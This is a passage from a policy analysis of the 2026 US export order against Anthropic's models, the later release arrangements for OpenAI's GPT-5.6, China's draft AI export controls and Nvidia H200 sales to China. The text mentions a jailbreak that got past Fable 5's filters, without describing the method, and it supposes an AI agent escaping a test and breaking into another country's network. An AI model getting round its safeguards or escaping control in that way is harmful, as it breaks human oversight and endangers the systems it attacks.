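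Both grounds also require an export of something the law controls. The Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, which a company can send abroad. Lutnick instead named the models themselves and treated access to them as an export, although the weights stay on the servers when someone in Paris uses Fable 5.

BIS had considered similar services three times and each time applied the export rules more narrowly than Lutnick did. In 2008, a company that rented out computing power over the internet asked whether the rules covered its business. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that they did not, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2011, BIS decided that having foreign employees maintain a cloud company's servers did not count as exporting customers' data to those employees,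 according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The third case, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to Fable 5. Foreign customers used an application on an American server without downloading it, and BIS found "no export of software".

These opinions help explain the worldwide shutdown. Cloud companies had relied on them for years and had little reason under export law to record their users' citizenship. Even Anthropic's own ban on Chinese customers was based on location and ownership, so it gave the company no way to identify foreign citizens in the US, such as a Canadian engineer in Seattle.

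However, the opinions leave the government more room than its critics acknowledge. The customers in the 2009 case ran their own programs, whereas Anthropic's model does the work itself and may supply knowledge that the customer lacks. In 2014 BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context", even though no software was exported. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that taught someone to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology. The government could use this argument to justify controls on dangerous answers. To cover help with a tax return as well, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

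The government might also argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign developer can distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. BIS does not treat giving someone object code as releasing the original program, even though a skilled engineer can work back to the original with a lot of effort. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power.

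Legion LegalTech, an American maker of litigation software with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the export control statutes. Its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case once access had returned. No judge ruled on the government's legal theory in that case, so the Commerce Department can use it again against another company.

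### What the government was worried about

The jailbreak is the best supported explanation for the order. Sacks, an unnamed administration official and Anthropic all described it as central, and the controls ended after Anthropic blocked the technique. Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but Amazon's warning could still have prompted that evaluation. The administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

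A ban on foreigners is an odd response to a jailbreak, though, because an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital could not. The administration most likely used export law because it was readily available. It wanted to act within a day, had just disavowed compulsory licensing of model releases, and had a procedure that took effect as soon as a letter arrived. The choice of law largely determined whom the order covered, so its coverage is weaker evidence of its purpose than usual.

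The evidence for a specifically Chinese threat is thin. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the order was partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Nolan's summary of the same report says the group used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. Access to Mythos would mean that Anthropic had lost control of a model meant for selected partners, whereas use of the jailbreak would mean that its public filters had failed. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order. Officials may have withheld intelligence, but if so, it is surprising that the published terms for restoring the models contain nothing aimed at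 Chinese users.

The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record that the government submitted to justify those measures "slim". When the export order came, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

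The government's treatment of the next powerful model is better evidence of its motives than either man's remarks. Within two weeks the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so its concern about hacking abilities was not just a pretext for punishing Anthropic. But the government had threatened Anthropic with prosecution rather than making a request. Part of the difference is that OpenAI had not yet released its model. The quarrel between Anthropic and the government may explain some of the rest, since they were already in court and had little reason to trust each other's account of a technical flaw.

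In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions another theory, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. He attributes it only to "some". The theory would explain why the order covered allies, but no other evidence for it has emerged.

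Rivalry with China therefore explains only part of the order. It added to the general fear, since a foreign military might well exploit a model that can break into computers, and Lutnick used a regulation written for that danger. But as far as is known, the order was triggered by a fault in the safeguards, and the remedy was a better filter. The order was also not part of a wider campaign against Chinese companies. As of mid-July, BIS had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global.

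Rivalry was also a reason to end the order quickly. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a fast settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Foreign politicians were already calling for models of their own. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks complained that "this is how you lose the AI race". He feared that the United States would slow itself down while the rest of the world ignored its rules.

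### The case for the order and Anthropic's objection

The strongest argument for the order is that the disruption it caused was temporary, while the harm it was meant to prevent might have been permanent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated." Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with filters added. Amazon had shown that the filters could fail, and on 12 June nobody in government could be sure how badly. The warning also came from an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic's product failed. If officials had waited two weeks for a full analysis and the delay had proved to be a mistake, they could not have taken back whatever attackers had learned.

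Anthropic replied that other models could do what Amazon had reported. It ran the same tasks on Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all three could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model, so the order did not deny China any capability that Amazon had drawn out of Fable 5.

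Anthropic also said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release any new ones. It accepted that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases if it did so under a statute, through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Amodei had argued for such a power days earlier, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

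Hoefer sees two standards behind the dispute. Anthropic asked what an attacker could do with Fable 5 that they could not do already. The order makes more sense if having a dangerous ability is enough to justify withdrawing a model, whether or not other models have it too. Officials need to know much less about what other models can do to apply the second standard, but it would cover nearly every frontier model.

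Anthropic's comparison is persuasive on the Amazon report, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large financial stake in the result. In its first statement, Anthropic described minor, already known flaws, and it mentioned the exploit code only in its later account. The comparison also does not show what a more determined attacker might have extracted by developing the technique further. The case for the order was therefore good on the first evening, when officials knew little, but weakened as soon as they could repeat the tests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the public had to wait 18 days.

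The government had no established remedy between doing nothing and shutting the models down. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) attributes this to the lack of a trusted, standard process for judging the risks of frontier models. A fixed deadline for repairs or a temporary block on all security-related requests to Fable 5, for example, would have addressed Amazon's finding without disrupting the hospital's other work.

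### Requests instead of orders

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners acceptable to the government. It was the first such request to an American company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected users.

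OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials would decide on each customer separately during the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI also publicly opposed making such a process the "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. CAISI tested the models further, with OpenAI engineers available in Washington, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July.

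| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of restriction | Licence requirement | Licence requirement | White House request |
| Availability beforehand | General public | A few Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| Narrowest access | No customers, from 12 June | No customers, from 12 June | About 20 companies, from 26 June |
| Next step | General public, 1 July | Over 100 US organisations, from 26 June | General public, 9 July |

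When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI approval, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This was legally correct, since no statute or published rule required OpenAI to ask permission. In practice, though, a company had to consider what had happened to Anthropic. A week later, Kessler told Congress that if companies did not follow the path in the June executive order, they now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

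In mid-July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could have the newest models. ChinaTechNews reprinted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic had picked its own partners for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had done the same for a similar programme called Daybreak. One source said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access. Trump's June order had given the clearinghouse the narrower job of coordinating the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. The White House again denied that it approved releases. CNBC's sources were anonymous, but the report is easier to believe than the denial because Altman's memo and Lutnick's list both describe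 officials choosing users by name.

The administration completed the voluntary framework at the beginning of August and presented it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but outsiders could not learn which models it covered, what thresholds it set or who the trusted partners were. A small laboratory therefore could not tell whether its next model would fall under the rules. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, and found companies confused about who was in it.

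The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described it as a licensing system in all but name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, likewise calls it voluntary "in name only". Both argue from the pressure on companies, because the executive order still disclaims any compulsory licence. The clearest test would come if a laboratory declined to take part and released a powerful model anyway, since the government would then have to accept the release or send another letter.

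The framework's secrecy makes it especially hard for other countries to plan around. American companies can apply to become trusted partners, even if they do not know the criteria. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. Two months later, Conner was still asking whether the rules barred American developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

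## China's plans to control exports of its own AI models

China began to tighten control over AI staff and companies before the US order of June 2026. On 26 May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Travel limits can make it harder for engineers to take their knowledge to foreign laboratories, which controls on files cannot prevent.

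Beijing had also been dealing with Manus, a start-up that tried to leave China. Manus makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), and it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for 2 to 2.5 billion dollars, a sale that would have given Meta technology developed in China. According to Rong (荣, 2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, several ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

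### What officials discussed in July

On 7 July Reuters reported that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) quotes Reuters as saying the meetings took place "over the past month", so they began at about the time of the US order against Anthropic. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that officials discussed limits on both open and closed models, including unreleased ones, and on who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. They also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal the technology.

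Chinese officials were also considering tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Three weeks later, when the US government accused Moonshot of distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) defended the technique as common practice.

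The scheme under discussion had tiers. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes the lowest and highest. A developer would only have to file some details with the government before offering a basic model abroad, while the most capable future models would stay in China. FDD mentions closer control and monitoring for stronger models between these tiers, presumably through some form of security review.

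China already has a procedure it could use for such a review. Hogue-Spears writes in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that since 2023 companies have had to pass a government security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the Chinese public an AI service that could influence opinion. By April 2025, 346 services had filed. Hogue-Spears argues that officials could extend the assessment from political content to dangerous abilities such as hacking without a new legal theory. But the tiers were never official policy. Gradient Flow stresses that the government had decided nothing and that the only written proposal came from an unofficial roundtable of legal scholars.

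Later in July the Financial Times reported more detailed options, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises. Foreign customers could keep using the most advanced Chinese models online but might no longer be able to download the weights. That would have left them as exposed to a sudden cut-off as Anthropic's customers were in June. Companies warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit the use of their models abroad.

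In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping left open whether China would keep allowing free downloads of its AI models. Some observers took his call to "encourage open source and openness" as a promise that it would. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi next spoke of the need to keep AI secure and controllable. China's rules on generative AI also call for equal emphasis on development and security. Webster concluded in August that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

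### What the October draft covers

On 16 October MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that was considerably milder than the July options and would add to an existing catalogue of controlled technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) describes two lists, one of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer one of technologies that require an export licence. MOFCOM's announcement (商务部, 2026) proposes 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power.

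The ministries propose only a few bans on AI exports. One covers large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for information that directly concerns national security and the economy. Another covers high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. They would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code.

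The restricted part reaches ordinary commercial models. Rong lists three tests, any one of which is enough to bring a model's core technology under control:

- The developer used at least 10^26 computational operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, need a licence whatever their size. The rule sets separate criteria for agents. It covers planning technology, for instance, if it can break a task into 20 or more steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy and complete at least 90 per cent of the steps. The restricted technologies also include AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), some designs for stacked AI chips and memory.

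Several leading Chinese models pass at least one of the tests. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, ranks in the top ten. But the ministries would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so Rong expects the rule to have no real effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it does not qualify for the exemption.

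MOFCOM's spokesperson explained when the rule applies in an interview that CCTV News (央视新闻) published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It covers restricted technology that moves from China to another country. If the bank in Jakarta uses Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API or website, the technology stays with Moonshot, so the rule does not apply. It also does not apply if the bank runs Kimi K3 weights it has already downloaded. But if the bank asks Baidu to install ERNIE 5.0 on the bank's own servers, Baidu needs a licence, which officials could refuse.

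A new open-weight model falls between these cases because its technology is not public until the weights are released. Suppose Moonshot finishes a successor to Kimi K3 that is large enough to pass one of the tests. Publishing the weights would count as an export, but the spokesperson promised an automatic licence for open-source releases, which a company should get more or less as soon as it files. Once the weights are public, the exemption applies and nobody needs a licence to download them. Moonshot would lose little time, but the government would learn of each release in advance and would have a procedure it could later tighten. Catherine Thorbecke likewise argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of models, although it is not doing so.

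### The registration duty already in force

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, and this includes exports already under way on that date. A company must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad, and when a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or gains control of the owner. MOFCOM can require registration in other cases by issuing a notice. The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price, and it must judge for itself whether the technology is on the list.

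News reports have blurred the difference between registration and a licence. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates the post as saying that the companies had "obtained" rights to release and license their models, which suggests official approval. The Chinese text, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, says only that they had completed registration and gone ahead with open-source release and licensing abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this. If the announcement is true, registration took less than a week and did not stop either company from publishing its work.

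The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. As far as is known, the ministries had not issued a final catalogue by the start of December, so the licence requirements and bans on AI were still proposals, and the registration duty remained in force.

### Where Beijing chose a narrower rule

| Subject | Options reported in July | Draft and interim rule of October |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of advanced models | Foreigners might no longer be able to download them | Automatic licences for new open releases; no control on weights already public |
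| Use over the internet | Would continue | Outside the controls |
| Most capable future models | Might stay in China | Licence needed to install closed ones abroad; ban if trained on core data |
| Training data | Limits on sending it abroad | Controls on models trained on sensitive data |
| Chips designed in China but made abroad | Foreign manufacturers such as TSMC might have to stop making them | Automatic licences for manufacturing abroad; controls on some design technology |
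| Foreign purchases of AI companies | Closer oversight | Compulsory registration if control of listed technology passes abroad |

The government retreated most on weights and chip manufacturing, probably in large part because of Chinese companies. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, that the published draft reflected many of the concerns that companies had raised about an earlier version. The account has reason to present the government as responsive, but the Financial Times had reported the companies' objections three months earlier. A ban on foreign manufacturing would also have hurt Chinese chip designers at a time when US controls limit what Chinese plants can make.

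Beijing did not loosen its controls on ownership. A change of control is one of the few events that a company must already register, and the Manus sale would clearly have qualified. The State Council's new rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July, may also cover such a sale. Rong describes the two sets of rules as complementary, with the investment rules governing how companies and their shareholders behave and the catalogue defining the technology that the state wants to keep.

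### Why Beijing wants controls

MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country. The ministry has adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001, and it points out that other major economies have similar controls. Some outside analysts see the revision as a reaction to foreign restrictions. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that the draft could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over AI and other technologies (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

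The dates support this explanation only in part. The order against Manus and the travel limits came before the June US order against Anthropic. Yuyuan Tantian also says officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026. The US order therefore did not start the process, but it may have drawn officials' attention to finished models, since the reported meetings with developers took place in the following weeks.

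The draft's design is much closer to an earlier American rule than to the June order. BIS's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, exempted published weights and did not restrict use over the internet, whereas the June order cut off such use. Chinese officials may have copied the older rule, or both governments may have found that a licence for moving technology abroad is easier to enforce than one for every foreign customer's request.

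Yuyuan Tantian says that China regulates the act of exporting, unlike the Diffusion Rule, under which BIS sorted countries by how much it trusted them. The draft applies to buyers in every country, but MOFCOM also promised extra help for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025. Members could therefore get easier access to Chinese technology, much as countries in BIS's top tier would have had easier access to American chips.

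The evidence better supports protection against foreign buyers as a motive. This motive fits the Manus case, the registration duty and the focus on closed technology. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue would help prevent others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge Chinese technology. Rivalry plays a part, because the buyer of Manus was American and Cui complained of countries that restrict China's research while forcing China to hand over technology. Still, a government might object to losing a promising company to a buyer from any country.

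Fear of misuse explains some of the proposed controls well, especially the ban on exporting technology for malicious code. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. MOFCOM's spokesperson spoke of "non-state actors" that might attack sensitive systems. But this fear does not explain why open releases would get automatic licences. If officials mainly wanted to prevent misuse, they would have more reason to restrict openly released weights, which nobody can recall, than a supervised installation at a foreign bank.

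The draft may also help China bargain with Washington. It came a few weeks after Xi visited the United States, where the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator now at the Asia Society Policy Institute, warned that the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might soon retaliate. China could use the draft in bargaining because the ministries can still soften it or make it stricter, and the inclusion of solar power, an industry China dominates, would add to the pressure. However, no one has reported that China offered to trade the controls for American concessions, and the preparations began months before Xi's visit.

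### The value of models that foreigners can keep

China's interest in foreign users limits how tightly it can restrict exports of its models. Hogue-Spears calls open weights the country's most successful strategy for spreading its models, especially in developing countries. Foreign start-ups and research institutions rely on Chinese models, and Thorbecke thinks a cut-off could hurt them even more than the Chinese industry. The harm to China would come partly from lost trust. After June, Chinese companies could offer foreign customers a model that would keep working whatever the developer's government decided, which Anthropic could not. A Chinese ban on downloads would have removed much of that advantage within months.

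The October draft lets companies keep the weights of models already released but leaves access to later models uncertain. A company that builds a product on Kimi K3, for example, cannot be sure that licences will still be automatic when Moonshot finishes a successor. The draft creates less uncertainty than the June order did, because officials described the Chinese rules in advance, asked for comments and did not disrupt existing customers. The uncertainty should also matter less to a bank that is happy with its present model than to a start-up that needs the latest abilities every year.

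Exports of closed models could suffer more. Another country's government would depend on a Chinese licence if it wanted to run a powerful closed model on its own servers, perhaps because it is not allowed to send citizens' data abroad. Chinese developers can avoid most of this difficulty by installing the model in a data centre they own abroad, since MOFCOM promised automatic licences for that as well. This would encourage Chinese companies to build more computing capacity in other countries. Governments there would get local service but would not control the machines.

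MOFCOM also promised automatic licences for technology that companies export to take part in international standard-setting. Beijing seems to want Chinese technology inside the common standards, while it keeps ownership of the companies that make it. It would have little reason to ease these exports if it wanted a separate Chinese system with its own rules.

### Talks with Washington

Each government's controls give the other a reason to add more. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) argued that both governments fear an attack on their networks with the other side's models. Chinese authorities had recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's products, citing flaws that would let the United States monitor those users, and two committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating the risks of Chinese models. MacCarthy expected the two governments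 to ban each other's models unless they found a way to reassure each other, and thought such bans would be expensive because many American companies use Chinese models.

MacCarthy proposes testing every model before release for a few agreed dangers: hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. A neutral standards body would write the tests, and authorised auditors would certify models that passed, whichever country they came from. Websites and cloud companies would host a foreign open-weight model only if it had a certificate. The governments could begin by exchanging information about risks and ways to measure them, without expecting an early agreement.

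This would give a government some basis for admitting a rival's model without having to trust the rival. But MacCarthy suggests that the United States could require American certificates, and that China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Beijing would probably see the American system as another way for the United States to control access. Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model after it has passed. And a test of a model's abilities cannot show whether its supplier will later withdraw it, the risk that worried foreign customers in June.

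In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. Chan says each government can use the channel to notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could explain what happened before Beijing mistook the intrusion for an attack. The two countries had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

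Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

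None of these reported agreements limits either country's export controls. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) warned that the planned dialogue was a sign of changing rivalry rather than easing tension, because both governments were tightening control of frontier AI. Events in the autumn supported this view. China published its draft the month after the dialogue began. Five days later, MOFCOM objected to American sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), and in November BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. The incident channel may still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but nothing reported so far obliges either government to warn the other, or hospitals and banks in other countries, before it cuts off a model.

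## Separate supply of chips and computing power

For most of 2026, the US allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but the Chinese government kept most H200s out. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for it in Taiwan. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but Chinese chips had yet to match it. Beijing's response therefore gives some idea of how much it will give up for a separate supply of chips when it has a choice.

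### How the H200s got stuck in Hong Kong

The US chip controls that began in 2022 had barred the H200 from China. In December 2025, after trade talks with Beijing, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms from 15 January. BIS had normally refused licences for such chips and would now judge each application separately, on several conditions:

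- Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports could not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample of the chips before they left.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, and the exporter had to list users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries who would reach the chips remotely.

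Chips made in Taiwan had to travel to the United States for testing before Nvidia could send them to China. The US government charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they entered the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the administration taxed the chips as imports.

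BIS did not relax its policy towards Chinese companies' operations in other countries. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, might get a licence to install H200s in Beijing, but BIS would normally refuse one for ByteDance's own data centre in Malaysia. ByteDance could still rent H200s in Malaysia from another company, and BIS did not address such rentals until November.

Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips by May. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By then Beijing was the main obstacle. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Chinese officials told companies that month they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train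 models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, the work of running a finished model, officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that they were to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply the power to run them. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

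Nvidia's reported sales are closer to the number of chips delivered than to the number stockpiled in Hong Kong. The company reported 2.4 billion dollars of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. A server with eight H200s had cost roughly 300,000 dollars in China a year earlier, so at similar prices those sales would amount to about 60,000 to 80,000 chips. Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the anonymous estimate may be too high. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

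### Why a government would refuse a better chip

According to Reuters' sources, Beijing worries most about depending on American technology. An H200 already in a Chinese data centre would keep working if Washington stopped allowing sales, but its owner might be unable to buy replacements or expand. Washington's repeated policy changes made this a serious risk. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules, and in July it said it would allow them again.

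Chinese chipmakers also need customers. Sales pay for the next design, and customers' engineers find faults that the maker's own tests miss. Each AI company would rather buy from Nvidia and let its competitors spend their time debugging Huawei's products. If they all do this, Huawei improves slowly and they all stay dependent on Nvidia. A government can prevent this by limiting imports for everyone at once. This explains why officials reserved inference for Chinese chips, since running models for hundreds of millions of users creates large and steady demand.

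The policy is expensive. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Companies would not pay that if Chinese chips were a good substitute.

Reducing dependence may not be Beijing's only motive. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Beijing may also have held out for a more advanced chip. But its different treatment of inference and training fits industrial policy better than either explanation, because a chip with a back door would be dangerous for training too.

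Beijing also did not manage to end demand for Nvidia's other products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that US rules allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. These cards use the same software as the H200. If the orders go through, the three companies' programmers will stay on Nvidia's platform even if no H200s leave Hong Kong.

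### CUDA, and what it takes to move to Huawei

That platform is CUDA, which Nvidia launched in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for general calculation. AI chips run small programs called kernels. One kernel might multiply two large grids of numbers, and another might pass the result to the next chip. CUDA provides a language for writing kernels, libraries of fast ready-made ones, and tools for making thousands of chips work together.

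Most AI developers never write a kernel because they describe their models in PyTorch, a free framework that calls the kernels for them. They can therefore easily overlook their dependence on Nvidia until they try another chip. Researchers mostly have Nvidia hardware, so they usually publish a new technique with a CUDA kernel first, which gives other laboratories a reason to buy Nvidia chips too.

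Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that makes the Ascend line of AI chips, has built its own equivalent, called CANN. It also offers a framework called MindSpore and an adapter that lets PyTorch run on Ascend chips. In August 2025 it said it would make CANN open source, so that outside programmers could repair and extend it. A company that wants to move a model from Nvidia to Huawei has to do roughly the following:

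1. Point PyTorch at Huawei's adapter, which may take only a few lines of code.
2. Find every kernel that has no Huawei counterpart and have specialists write one.
3. Convert the weights if the chip does not support their number format. DeepSeek published its V3 model in an 8-bit format that Huawei's Ascend 910C cannot use directly.
4. Divide the model among the chips again, because Huawei's have different amounts of memory and different connections.
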